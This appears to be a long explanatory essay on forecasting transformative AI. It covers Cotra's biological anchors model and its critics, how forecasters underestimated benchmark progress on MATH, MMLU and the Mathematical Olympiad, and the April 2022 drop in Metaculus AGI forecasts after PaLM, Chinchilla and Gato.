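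The medium-horizon anchor, which requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, shows how these factors combine. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, so a billion-dollar training run would provide 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2040, spending would reach about $180 billion and each dollar would buy 64 times as much compute, enough for roughly 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Twenty years of better algorithms would have cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. The run would still be too small by a factor of six or seven, but further growth would close that gap by the mid-2040s. Cotra's own curves flatten gradually as they near their limits, so they give later dates than this simplified calculation.

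With all the anchors combined, the chance that a project can afford the computation to train a transformative model is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and it reaches 50% in 2052. Transformative AI could come later than these dates if data ran short or governments stopped the work, or sooner if someone found a cheaper method than the brute-force approach of training one giant model. Cotra judged that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that gave a median anywhere from 2040 to 2080. She later wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) that the results were also close to what she believed overall at the time.

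Part of the remaining doubt about the late century comes from the assumed limits on algorithms and hardware. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* notes that the curve levels off because gains from algorithms run out after about 45 years and gains from cheaper hardware after about 50, leaving only economic growth to add computation. Anyone who thinks those limits are too strict would give a higher chance of transformative AI by 2100.

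### Would much less computation be enough?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later joined OpenAI, accepted Cotra's framework but thought her estimates of the computation required were too high. In his essay *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagined that everyone in 2020 had suddenly received a trillion times more computation (12 orders of magnitude, or "OOMs") and considered what they could have built with the ideas they already had. He sketched five projects, including a vastly larger successor to GPT-3 and a rerun of evolution in a simulated world, and thought it very likely that at least one would be transformative.

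A trillion times the computation of GPT-3 is around 10³⁵ FLOP, and Cotra put only about half of her probability below that level. A reader who agrees with Kokotajlo has to put much more below it, including some on amounts that companies could soon afford. For example, someone who spread 80% evenly over the twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3 would put 20% on the first three, which Cotra expected a company to be able to afford by 2025.

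The argument depends on the reader's intuition about projects that nobody could attempt, but it does expose a tension in Cotra's weights. One reader on LessWrong objected that she had already made the lifetime anchor a thousand times more demanding to allow for what evolution builds into a baby, but still gave it only 5%. Spreading the probability evenly between existing models and the evolution anchor would give it about 25%. Cotra's answer in the report was that if so little computation were enough, AI should already have been earning far more money than it was.

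Kokotajlo later recalled that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet, changed each input to what he thought was right and got a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same model can produce either 2030 or 2050, people probably start with an intuition and choose inputs to match it. Kokotajlo recalled that working with the model had changed his intuitions, although he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

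### Can biology say anything about the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021). He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

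Yudkowsky also objected to treating progress in algorithms as a steady halving of the computation required. With the methods of 2006, playing Go as well as AlphaGo would have required an absurd amount of computation. Researchers reached that level by finding different methods, and he expected AGI to come from another such change. He expected it before 2050 because, if existing methods were going to take 30 more years, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them first.

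The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained the dispute to a wider audience in *Biological Anchors*, partly by retelling Yudkowsky's essay as a dialogue. In Alexander's version, Open Philanthropy points out that the same method would also have given a date near 2050 if applied years earlier. This does not reassure Yudkowsky, who expects that two years before AGI arrives, somebody will publish a biological estimate that it is 30 years away.

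Yudkowsky offered no method for estimating when AGI will arrive. A reader on LessWrong replied that any timeline depends on some estimate of the resources AGI requires, even if the anchors are discarded. Yudkowsky's essay gives a reason to trust the 2050 median less, but the claim that AGI will arrive earlier also depends on a guess about how soon researchers will find better AI methods.

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (December 2021) that most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly does not make. Cotra had not claimed that transformative AI would come from training one enormous model at the predicted cost. The method still influenced Karnofsky's timelines more than anything except the opinions of people he trusted.

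In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had described to him, but found the method useful for setting rough limits on the date. He argued that if a brute-force approach becomes affordable this century, it is hard to be confident that AI will take longer than that, whatever method succeeds. Even with only the evolution anchor, by far the most demanding, the chance reaches 50% around 2090. This is a good argument against the view that AI won't arrive before 2100, but it is much less help in choosing between 2035 and 2050.

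Alexander gave the report some weight in 2022, but not much. His support depended on the assumptions that engineered things usually come within a few orders of magnitude of evolved ones in efficiency and that more computation reliably advances AI.

### Did the result depend on a few weak inputs?

nostalgebraist, who had also criticised the argument from GPT-3, thought that the report's length and detail hid how few inputs mattered. In his view the model mainly restated an assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, a project can eventually afford almost anything, even a simulation of evolution. He added that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers, and quoted Cotra's admission that she had done "very little research" on the subject. He didn't blame her for admitting it, but he thought she had spent her time on the wrong parts of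 the model.

Others made similar complaints. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) noted that Cotra had spent little time on hardware prices, algorithms and spending compared with the computation requirements for 2020. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argued that her final range of dates was too narrow because she gave single values to some of the main inputs, which were uncertain and could change over time. He also expected algorithms to improve faster than she did. His own version, from late 2022, gave 2036 as the median year by which the required computation would be affordable.

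Other people's inputs could also push the date later. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of $35 million for the cost of the most expensive training run up to 2025. Cotra had assumed $1 billion. With the group's figures, her model gives only a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070.

### A case for AI within decades, and an estimate to argue against

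Outside the alignment community, 2050 was a striking median forecast for a researcher at a large funder to publish, and the report's more than 200 pages gave sceptics specific assumptions to dispute. In 2022 Epoch AI thought the report had probably had a major influence on many AI safety researchers, although few had read all of it. A review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) called it the best thing written on the subject and compared it to a climate model. The reviewer wanted every discussion of timelines to start with the report, but thought its estimates of the computing power required should be substantially lower.

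Inside the community, 2050 was a late date; the middle forecast in the 2017 exercise at Oxford had been 2034. The report had made the case for AI within decades, but it also became the long estimate that others argued against, because people who expected AI sooner could now say which of Cotra's numbers they would change. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own estimate part of the way towards theirs.

### What later data showed about the inputs

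In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a revised model in which AI speeds up its own development as it improves. This moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of both models with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020 and with projections of companies' plans. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander used this comparison to work out why Cotra's date now looked too late.

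Spending and hardware prices had gone roughly as Cotra and Davidson expected, which was a considerable success, since few people in 2020 predicted billion-dollar training runs. Neither forecaster had accounted for companies training their models for longer, which somewhat increased the computation used. Their large error was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, when Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling every year.

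Growth in computation and in algorithmic efficiency multiply together to give the growth in effective compute. By Alexander's account the forecasters had expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and it actually grew 10.7 times. (He also gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for computation alone, before any gain from algorithms.) Take a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2020, from GPT-3's roughly 10²³ FLOP to a requirement of 10³⁵. The number of years needed to close it is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the annual growth:

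| Annual growth in effective compute | Calculation | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 12 ÷ 0.556 | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7 times | 12 ÷ 1.029 | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting only the forecast's rate of algorithmic progress gives growth of about 8.3 times a year and closes the gap in 13 years, so that input accounts for nearly all of the difference. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected combined growth to slow to at most about 2.6 times a year after 2025, and to slow further as her trends approached their limits.

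The low figure began with an OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation successive programs needed to match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, at classifying photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. By 2019 the best program needed 44 times less, which is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 68% a year.

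Cotra then lengthened the halving time to make the estimate more cautious. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow, well-defined test, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so any savings would have to carry over from other tasks. Training such a model might also require progress on several separate problems at once. She warned that readers could reasonably shorten the halving time instead.

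The caution explains less than half of the error. At the original 68% a year, the gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 18 years, compared with 22 at her rate and 13 at the measured one. The rest of the error came from the choice of task. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of progress varies about tenfold between tasks, and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the savings. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019. Hernandez and Brown had found faster improvement in some language and game-playing systems, which was already some evidence that image classifiers were a poor guide.

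The biological comparisons attracted most of the argument but mattered less. Alexander reports that the result hardly changes if the medium-horizon anchor is the only one in the model, because the higher and lower anchors roughly balance. He also thinks the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, since AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds but are not yet AGI. This doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each data point in training, and she considered it quite possible that a model trained on short tasks would learn to do long ones.

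Alexander's judgement of Yudkowsky's critique is mixed. No new approach had replaced deep learning by 2026, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in effective compute, as Cotra had assumed. But Yudkowsky had expected either deep learning or something better to succeed before 2050, and Alexander thinks he was right to lean towards earlier dates. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast made in 2026.

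With Epoch AI's numbers, Davidson's model puts AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, which is weaker support than a match with events would be. The forecast also assumes that rapid growth continues, and companies cannot raise their spending at the same rate indefinitely.

The corrected rate for algorithms is an estimate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a similar rate, about 3.5 times a year, from the relationship between training computation and the length of tasks that models can complete within two families of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* questions what such figures measure. It credits one well-known innovation, which uses only part of a network for each token, with a two- to threefold gain, and finds that five other improvements together add less than 1.5 times. These are total gains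 over several years, so they explain only a small part of a yearly tripling of efficiency.

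## How badly did forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks in 2021 and 2022?

Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, but came close on two tests of computer vision. The clearest record comes from a forecasting contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began in August 2021. Its forecasters expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, and Google's Minerva solved 50%. Benchmark forecasts are much easier to check than timelines because the results arrive within a few years, but it is unclear how far a surprise on a benchmark should shorten anyone's timeline.

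### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt's group commissioned the forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores. Such platforms typically use a scoring rule that pays forecasters most, on average, for reporting what they really believe.

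| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | School competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions from school, college and professional exams | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Classifying small pictures that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

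Steinhardt also checked whether each result fell within the forecasters' 90% interval, the range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The MATH and MMLU results fell outside it, and the other two fell inside. Progress was slower than predicted only on adversarial CIFAR-10.

Minerva nearly reached the 2025 forecast for MATH three years early. That forecast had seemed bold when the contest opened. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the benchmark, wrote in 2021 that he wasn't sure his own range would have included 50% by 2025.

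The size of the miss was partly due to luck. Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the date of the first forecasts' deadline. Until then, the best published score on MATH was 6.9%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have appeared too optimistic about the first year.

### How Minerva reached 50%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google researchers further trained PaLM, the company's existing general language model, in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The training data was 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, processed to preserve the formulas. The researchers then prompted the model with four problems and their worked solutions so that it would write out its reasoning before answering.

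Finally, they had the model attempt each problem many times (64 times for the largest version) and took the most common answer. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so the wrong answers vary, while the correct ones match.

| Parameters | PaLM | After technical training | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
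| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM scored only 8.8%, so size alone would not have beaten the forecast. After the technical training, the smallest model scored higher than that with about one-sixtieth of the parameters. Larger models still scored higher than smaller ones once the better methods were in place, as the last column shows.

In mid-2021 the forecasters had seen little more than GPT-2 trained on such problems and GPT-3 given a few examples. Neither model had written out its reasoning or chosen the most common answer from many attempts. So most of what the forecasters missed was better methods that a company could apply to a model it already had. In her 2020 report, Cotra similarly underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve.

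Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They took 100 problems it had solved with high agreement, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 others, its accuracy did not clearly drop. The benchmark scores only the final answer, and they estimated that about 8% of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers rested on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest level.

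A 50% score was also well short of expert-level mathematics. On Poland's national school exam, the same mid-sized model scored 57%, matching the national average for 2021, and the largest model scored 65%.

### Were the forecasters unusually bad?

Steinhardt considered several excuses for the forecasters. The prize money averaged only about $20 per person per question, so they may not have tried very hard. Hypermind's interface limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions, which could have made their intervals too narrow. They might also have lacked the right skills, since most forecasting tournaments are about geopolitics.

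Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, had published his own predictions for MATH and MMLU. He thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if the interface had let him express his full uncertainty, which suggests that the surprise was real. He was less sure about MMLU, giving a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the result inside his interval.

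Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of accomplished forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast performance on the MATH benchmark in 2026, using a probability distribution of any shape. In 2022, Minerva's score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse. He had expected slower progress than the Hypermind forecasters, and he believed that most researchers expected slower progress than he did. One person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far too hard for existing models. This is weak evidence, as he acknowledged, because researchers had not recorded their predictions. He invited them to register forecasts for the following year.

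### The persuasion tournament

A larger exercise ran from June to the end of October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 80 "superforecasters", people with proven records in earlier tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other risks. They refined their forecasts over four stages, working in teams and competing for prizes awarded for persuasive written arguments (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

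One forecasting question was when a single system would meet four criteria, including passing a two-hour conversation test with judges trying to expose it as a machine and doing well on interview-level programming problems. These criteria were harder to meet than those in Metaculus's weak AGI question and easier than those in its harder companion.

The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The median was 2046 for both the experts and the nine AI specialists who answered. On Metaculus at the time, the weak question stood at 2028 and the harder one at 2040. The discussion narrowed the spread of the superforecasters' estimates by 38%, while the spread among the AI specialists grew by 35%.

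Small changes in the question again produced very different answers. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that cheap AI would be able to fully replace human labour, or bring an equally profound change, by 2070. About 26% of them thought this was at least 50% likely, but about 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

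| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts assigned two to four times as much probability to the actual outcomes as the superforecasters did, but both groups underestimated progress. In the first stage, around July 2022, some superforecasters expected so little progress that their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. They later raised it, and one team cited Steinhardt's results in its written argument as a warning not to underestimate progress.

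The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Neither was cautious about technology in general, since both overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Individual forecasters also did no better than they would have by predicting no change or by extending the current trend.

### Odds on the Mathematical Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent members of the alignment community, had already disagreed about the Olympiad forecast. In November 2021 they were looking for a short-term prediction on which their views differed. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more plausible. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. A gold medal usually requires solving five problems, though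 in some years four are enough.

Metaculus then gave about an 8% chance that an AI would win gold by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano first said 4%, then looked through the previous ten contests and found more than he had expected in which an AI might win gold. He thought gold looked possible in two, tough but possible in four and unlikely in four.

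In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave final probabilities of 8% to an AI winning a gold medal at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem at one of them under the same conditions. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem as number 6, or number 3 if number 6 was geometry or if number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem, so the two men disagreed on record only about the gold medal.

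In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but they needed two to three days of computation and human experts to translate the problems into a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of the company's Gemini model solved five of the six problems a year later, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The Olympiad's coordinators gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

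OpenAI announced the same score. The programmer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the company's statement that its model followed the human contestants' rules, with no tools or internet access. Willison notes that both models solved problems 1 to 5 but not problem 6.

Yudkowsky was therefore the better forecaster of the gold medal, and according to a comment under Christiano's post, a prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation. But problem 6 in 2025 was combinatorics, which made it the hardest under Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, wrote in 2022 that on some past papers a machine could score 35 points without being anywhere near able to solve the combinatorics problem at the end. However,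 he had imagined specialised solvers, and the models of 2025 wrote general proofs.

Christiano gave Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit for the gold medal, because Yudkowsky had assigned it twice the probability that Christiano had. This was a modest victory, since Yudkowsky had still thought that an AI probably would not win.

AI models soon solved the remaining problem too. In July 2026, *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that a model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote had solved all six problems at that year's contest. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, and The Standard covered both results in *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest*.

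### Did later forecasts improve?

After the 2022 results surprised forecasters, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated progress on MATH, where the best score by then was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. He underestimated progress on MMLU, where the result was at the 66th percentile. Metaculus users did about as well as he did, or slightly better.

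Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but again badly underestimated progress on MMLU. Steinhardt had warned that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two published methods would probably give about 74%.

He also revised his opinion of experts. AI specialists in the persuasion tournament had given a median forecast of 80% for MATH in 2024, almost the same as his own. Those who entered may have been better informed than the typical researcher, but he thought effort mattered too. His earlier impression had come from hallway conversations, and people are more careful when they have to write down a number.

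A survey of 421 people, run by the website AI Digest, tested forecasts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
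| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasters expected rapid progress and were mostly right. Their forecasts were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, but too high on SWE-bench Verified. The survey had attracted people with short timelines, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030, so their accuracy doesn't show that forecasters in general had improved. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others, but were no more accurate.

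The survey's respondents were less accurate about revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, though Epoch AI concluded that revenue had also grown faster than respondents expected. Respondents overestimated, however, how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem.

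### From a surprising score to a shorter timeline

Christiano had said before the event that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%. This moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating a gold medal as twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. He had given a gold medal an 8% chance, so to be consistent he would have to lower the 25% only slightly, to about 24%, without one. Few people who shortened their timelines after a benchmark result had said beforehand how much they would change them, so it is hard to tell whether they moved by a reasonable amount.

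The case for shortening timelines somewhat is still good. On MATH, separate groups of forecasters had all expected slower progress, including one that Steinhardt paid well and allowed to express its uncertainty. Many people had also thought that language models lacked mathematical skill. Anyone who held a long timeline because they thought models could not reason through several steps had less reason to hold it after June 2022. The Metaculus forecast for an Olympiad gold medal also dropped from about ten years away to about seven.

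A jump on MATH was likely, though, because researchers design benchmarks to be hard for current models, and few had tried this one when the forecasters made their predictions. A reader of Steinhardt's results recalled that the best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. If scores on new benchmarks often jump like this, the forecasters should have used wider intervals, and their miss is weaker evidence about how close AGI is. Christiano made a similar point about the Olympiad. He thought a win there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields, because so few people had worked on proving theorems by machine.

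The two large misses in Steinhardt's contest were also related, since better language models raised the scores on both MATH and MMLU, so they should count for less than two independent surprises. Progress on the vision tests was close to expectations, though slower than expected on the one that measured robustness. A system that fails when someone tampers with its input would be hard to trust with much of the economy, so slow progress on robustness could delay transformative AI. The slow progress worried Steinhardt because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than ability.

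High scores also may not carry over to ordinary work. RE-Bench was designed to track the automation of AI research, but Epoch AI points out that its tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research can involve many tasks at once and millions of lines of code. The revenue figures are some evidence that AI's abilities do carry over, since customers were paying for AI sooner than even these optimistic forecasters expected.

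One LessWrong reader wrote that Steinhardt's results had made them gloomier about AI risk than any other post that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason". That reaction is understandable when something happens that good forecasters had given a tiny chance. The Forecasting Research Institute found no support in its data for the idea that the people who came closest on benchmarks should also be trusted on the longer term. Participants' accuracy on its 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. However, only some of those questions concerned AI, and the comparison was with estimates of risk, so the finding doesn't show whether people who are more accurate on AI benchmarks also have more accurate timelines.

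## Was the sharp drop in forecasts in April 2022 caused by evidence or by social influence?

Evidence and social influence probably both contributed, but the published figures aren't enough to tell how much each did. In mid-April 2022, the median date on Metaculus's weak AGI question moved about nine years earlier within days. Several impressive AI systems and several alarmed LessWrong posts had just appeared. The question also gained 70 forecasters in a month, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts much more weight than old ones, so a small group could have caused most of the drop. But panic is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the forecast stayed early after the alarm had passed, and by July the site's top forecasters also expected an early date.

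### Six weeks of news

- 29 March: DeepMind published a study of how to divide a computing budget between a model's size and its training data, along with a model called Chinchilla that tested the answer.
- 1 April: Eliezer Yudkowsky posted "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong.
- 4 April: Google announced PaLM, the language model with 540 billion parameters that it later turned into Minerva.
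- 6 April: OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
- By 8 April: a LessWrong user called on the leaders of effective altruism to pull a "fire alarm" for short timelines.
- 10 April: the same user retracted the call.
- 12 May: LessWrong users were discussing Gato, a DeepMind system that performs hundreds of different tasks.

Yudkowsky's post was more about humanity's chance of survival than about timelines. According to a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, the post's main claims were that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for aligning AI, and that people should still try to improve the odds, which Yudkowsky called dying with dignity. The title of Yudkowsky's post was an April Fool's joke, but a MIRI colleague explained, with his approval, that the pessimism was sincere.

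*It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) gave a chance of over 30% that AI systems would become extremely dangerous in only three to seven years. Readers quoted an earlier version that had called two to five years "quite likely". The post's evidence was PaLM and two projects that connected language models to other systems, including robots. According to the post, researchers could combine these pieces, with moderate effort, into a system capable of long-term decisions. The alarm it proposed was a campaign among AI experts for limits on computation.

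Readers objected that the post contained no plan and that a botched alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly designed rules. One suggested that announcements simply cluster before major conferences. The author then called the post rash and withdrew the appeal, but stood by the probability. The economics blog Marginal Revolution covered the post and its retraction in *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?*, which joked that LessWrong was one of the few places where people could be shamed for not being Bayesian enough.

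### What Chinchilla showed

Since 2020, laboratories had followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to use most of any extra computation to make models larger. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, has over 100 billion more parameters than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) found that it was a mistake to put most of the extra computation into model size.

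They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and compared models that had used the same amount of computation. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size. Smaller models had too little capacity, and larger ones used up the budget before they had read enough text. One of the formulas they fitted expresses this trade-off:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model. The middle term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the last term is the extra loss from having too little data. If D stays at 300 billion, enlarging the model shrinks only the middle term.

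Training computation is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can increase one only by reducing the other. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance in three ways, and each time found that N and D should both grow roughly with the square root of the budget. With ten times the computation, a laboratory should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times the data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, the model would be 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger.

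They tested the result by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| Average score on 62 BIG-bench tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU and took much less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues noted in their paper that its MMLU score was also above the 63.4% that Steinhardt's forecasters had expected for June 2023.

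The earlier rule was wrong partly because of how Kaplan and colleagues measured short training runs. Training normally makes smaller and smaller adjustments as it nears its end, but they used the same schedule of adjustments for every run, whatever its length. This made training on less data look less effective than it was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that they extrapolated from runs that stopped early, which favoured larger models trained for fewer steps.

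The main result has held up. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the precision Hoffmann and colleagues reported for one of their three estimates. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) found that the uncertainty range should have been more than forty times wider, but its central estimate still has parameters and data growing equally.

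Chinchilla gave people a reason to shorten their timelines, because it showed that laboratories could train better models on the computers they already had. This was a one-time gain, since a laboratory can correct a bad balance between model size and training data only once. The same result also gave people a reason to lengthen their timelines. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need 221 times Gopher's computation and 21 trillion tokens of text to be worth training at that size. People who had expected progress to come from ever larger models now had to ask where that much text would come from.

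### How far the Metaculus forecast fell

These are readings of the weak AGI question that people wrote down at the time or soon after:

| When | Median date |
|---|---|
| August to November 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | about 2042 |
| Mid-April 2022 | 2036, or 2033 in another account |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| After Gato, May 2022 | January 2027 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
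| 3 July 2022 | March 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |

The accounts differ slightly. The early-April figure is inferred from a report that the date had just moved six years earlier, to 2036. Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) gives 2033 for both 2020 and mid-April 2022, and says the forecast drifted around the 2040s in between. Most of the later readings come from *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post repeatedly updated with the new date. RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We’ve Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* reports that the May drop started from June 2033, although the median had already reached January 2032 in April. Either the forecast had moved later again or the article used an old figure.

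Some people reported the April drop as a change in the forecast date of AGI, partly because Anthony's question has also had a title about the first "artificial general intelligence system". The separate, stronger question gave later dates and was very unstable. Its median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September and 2040 at the end of October.

### Did the papers justify the drop?

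PaLM and Chinchilla were relevant to the weak question because they were clear advances in language, and the question requires one system to handle language, school mathematics and a video game. A reader of the Metaculus figures suggested that in 2021 forecasters had moved their predicted dates later because OpenAI had not announced a successor to GPT-3, then moved them earlier again when they saw PaLM as equivalent to one. If so, they were responding to evidence both times. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* also found weak signs that the site's users had been expecting more AI progress than occurred, which would have been a good reason to move their dates later.

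Gato was even more relevant to the weak question because it made the single system that the question requires look more achievable. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single network, on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them.

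Gato was much weaker evidence about AGI in any broader sense. The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI* reported that Nando de Freitas, who co-wrote the Gato paper, had declared "it's all about scale now", but objected that a general intelligence could learn new things without prior training. A commenter on *Gato as the Dawn of Early AGI* compared prompting Gato to picking a file from a drive full of existing models, because a new task still required fine-tuning. The commenter thought Chinchilla, by contrast, had advanced what was possible.

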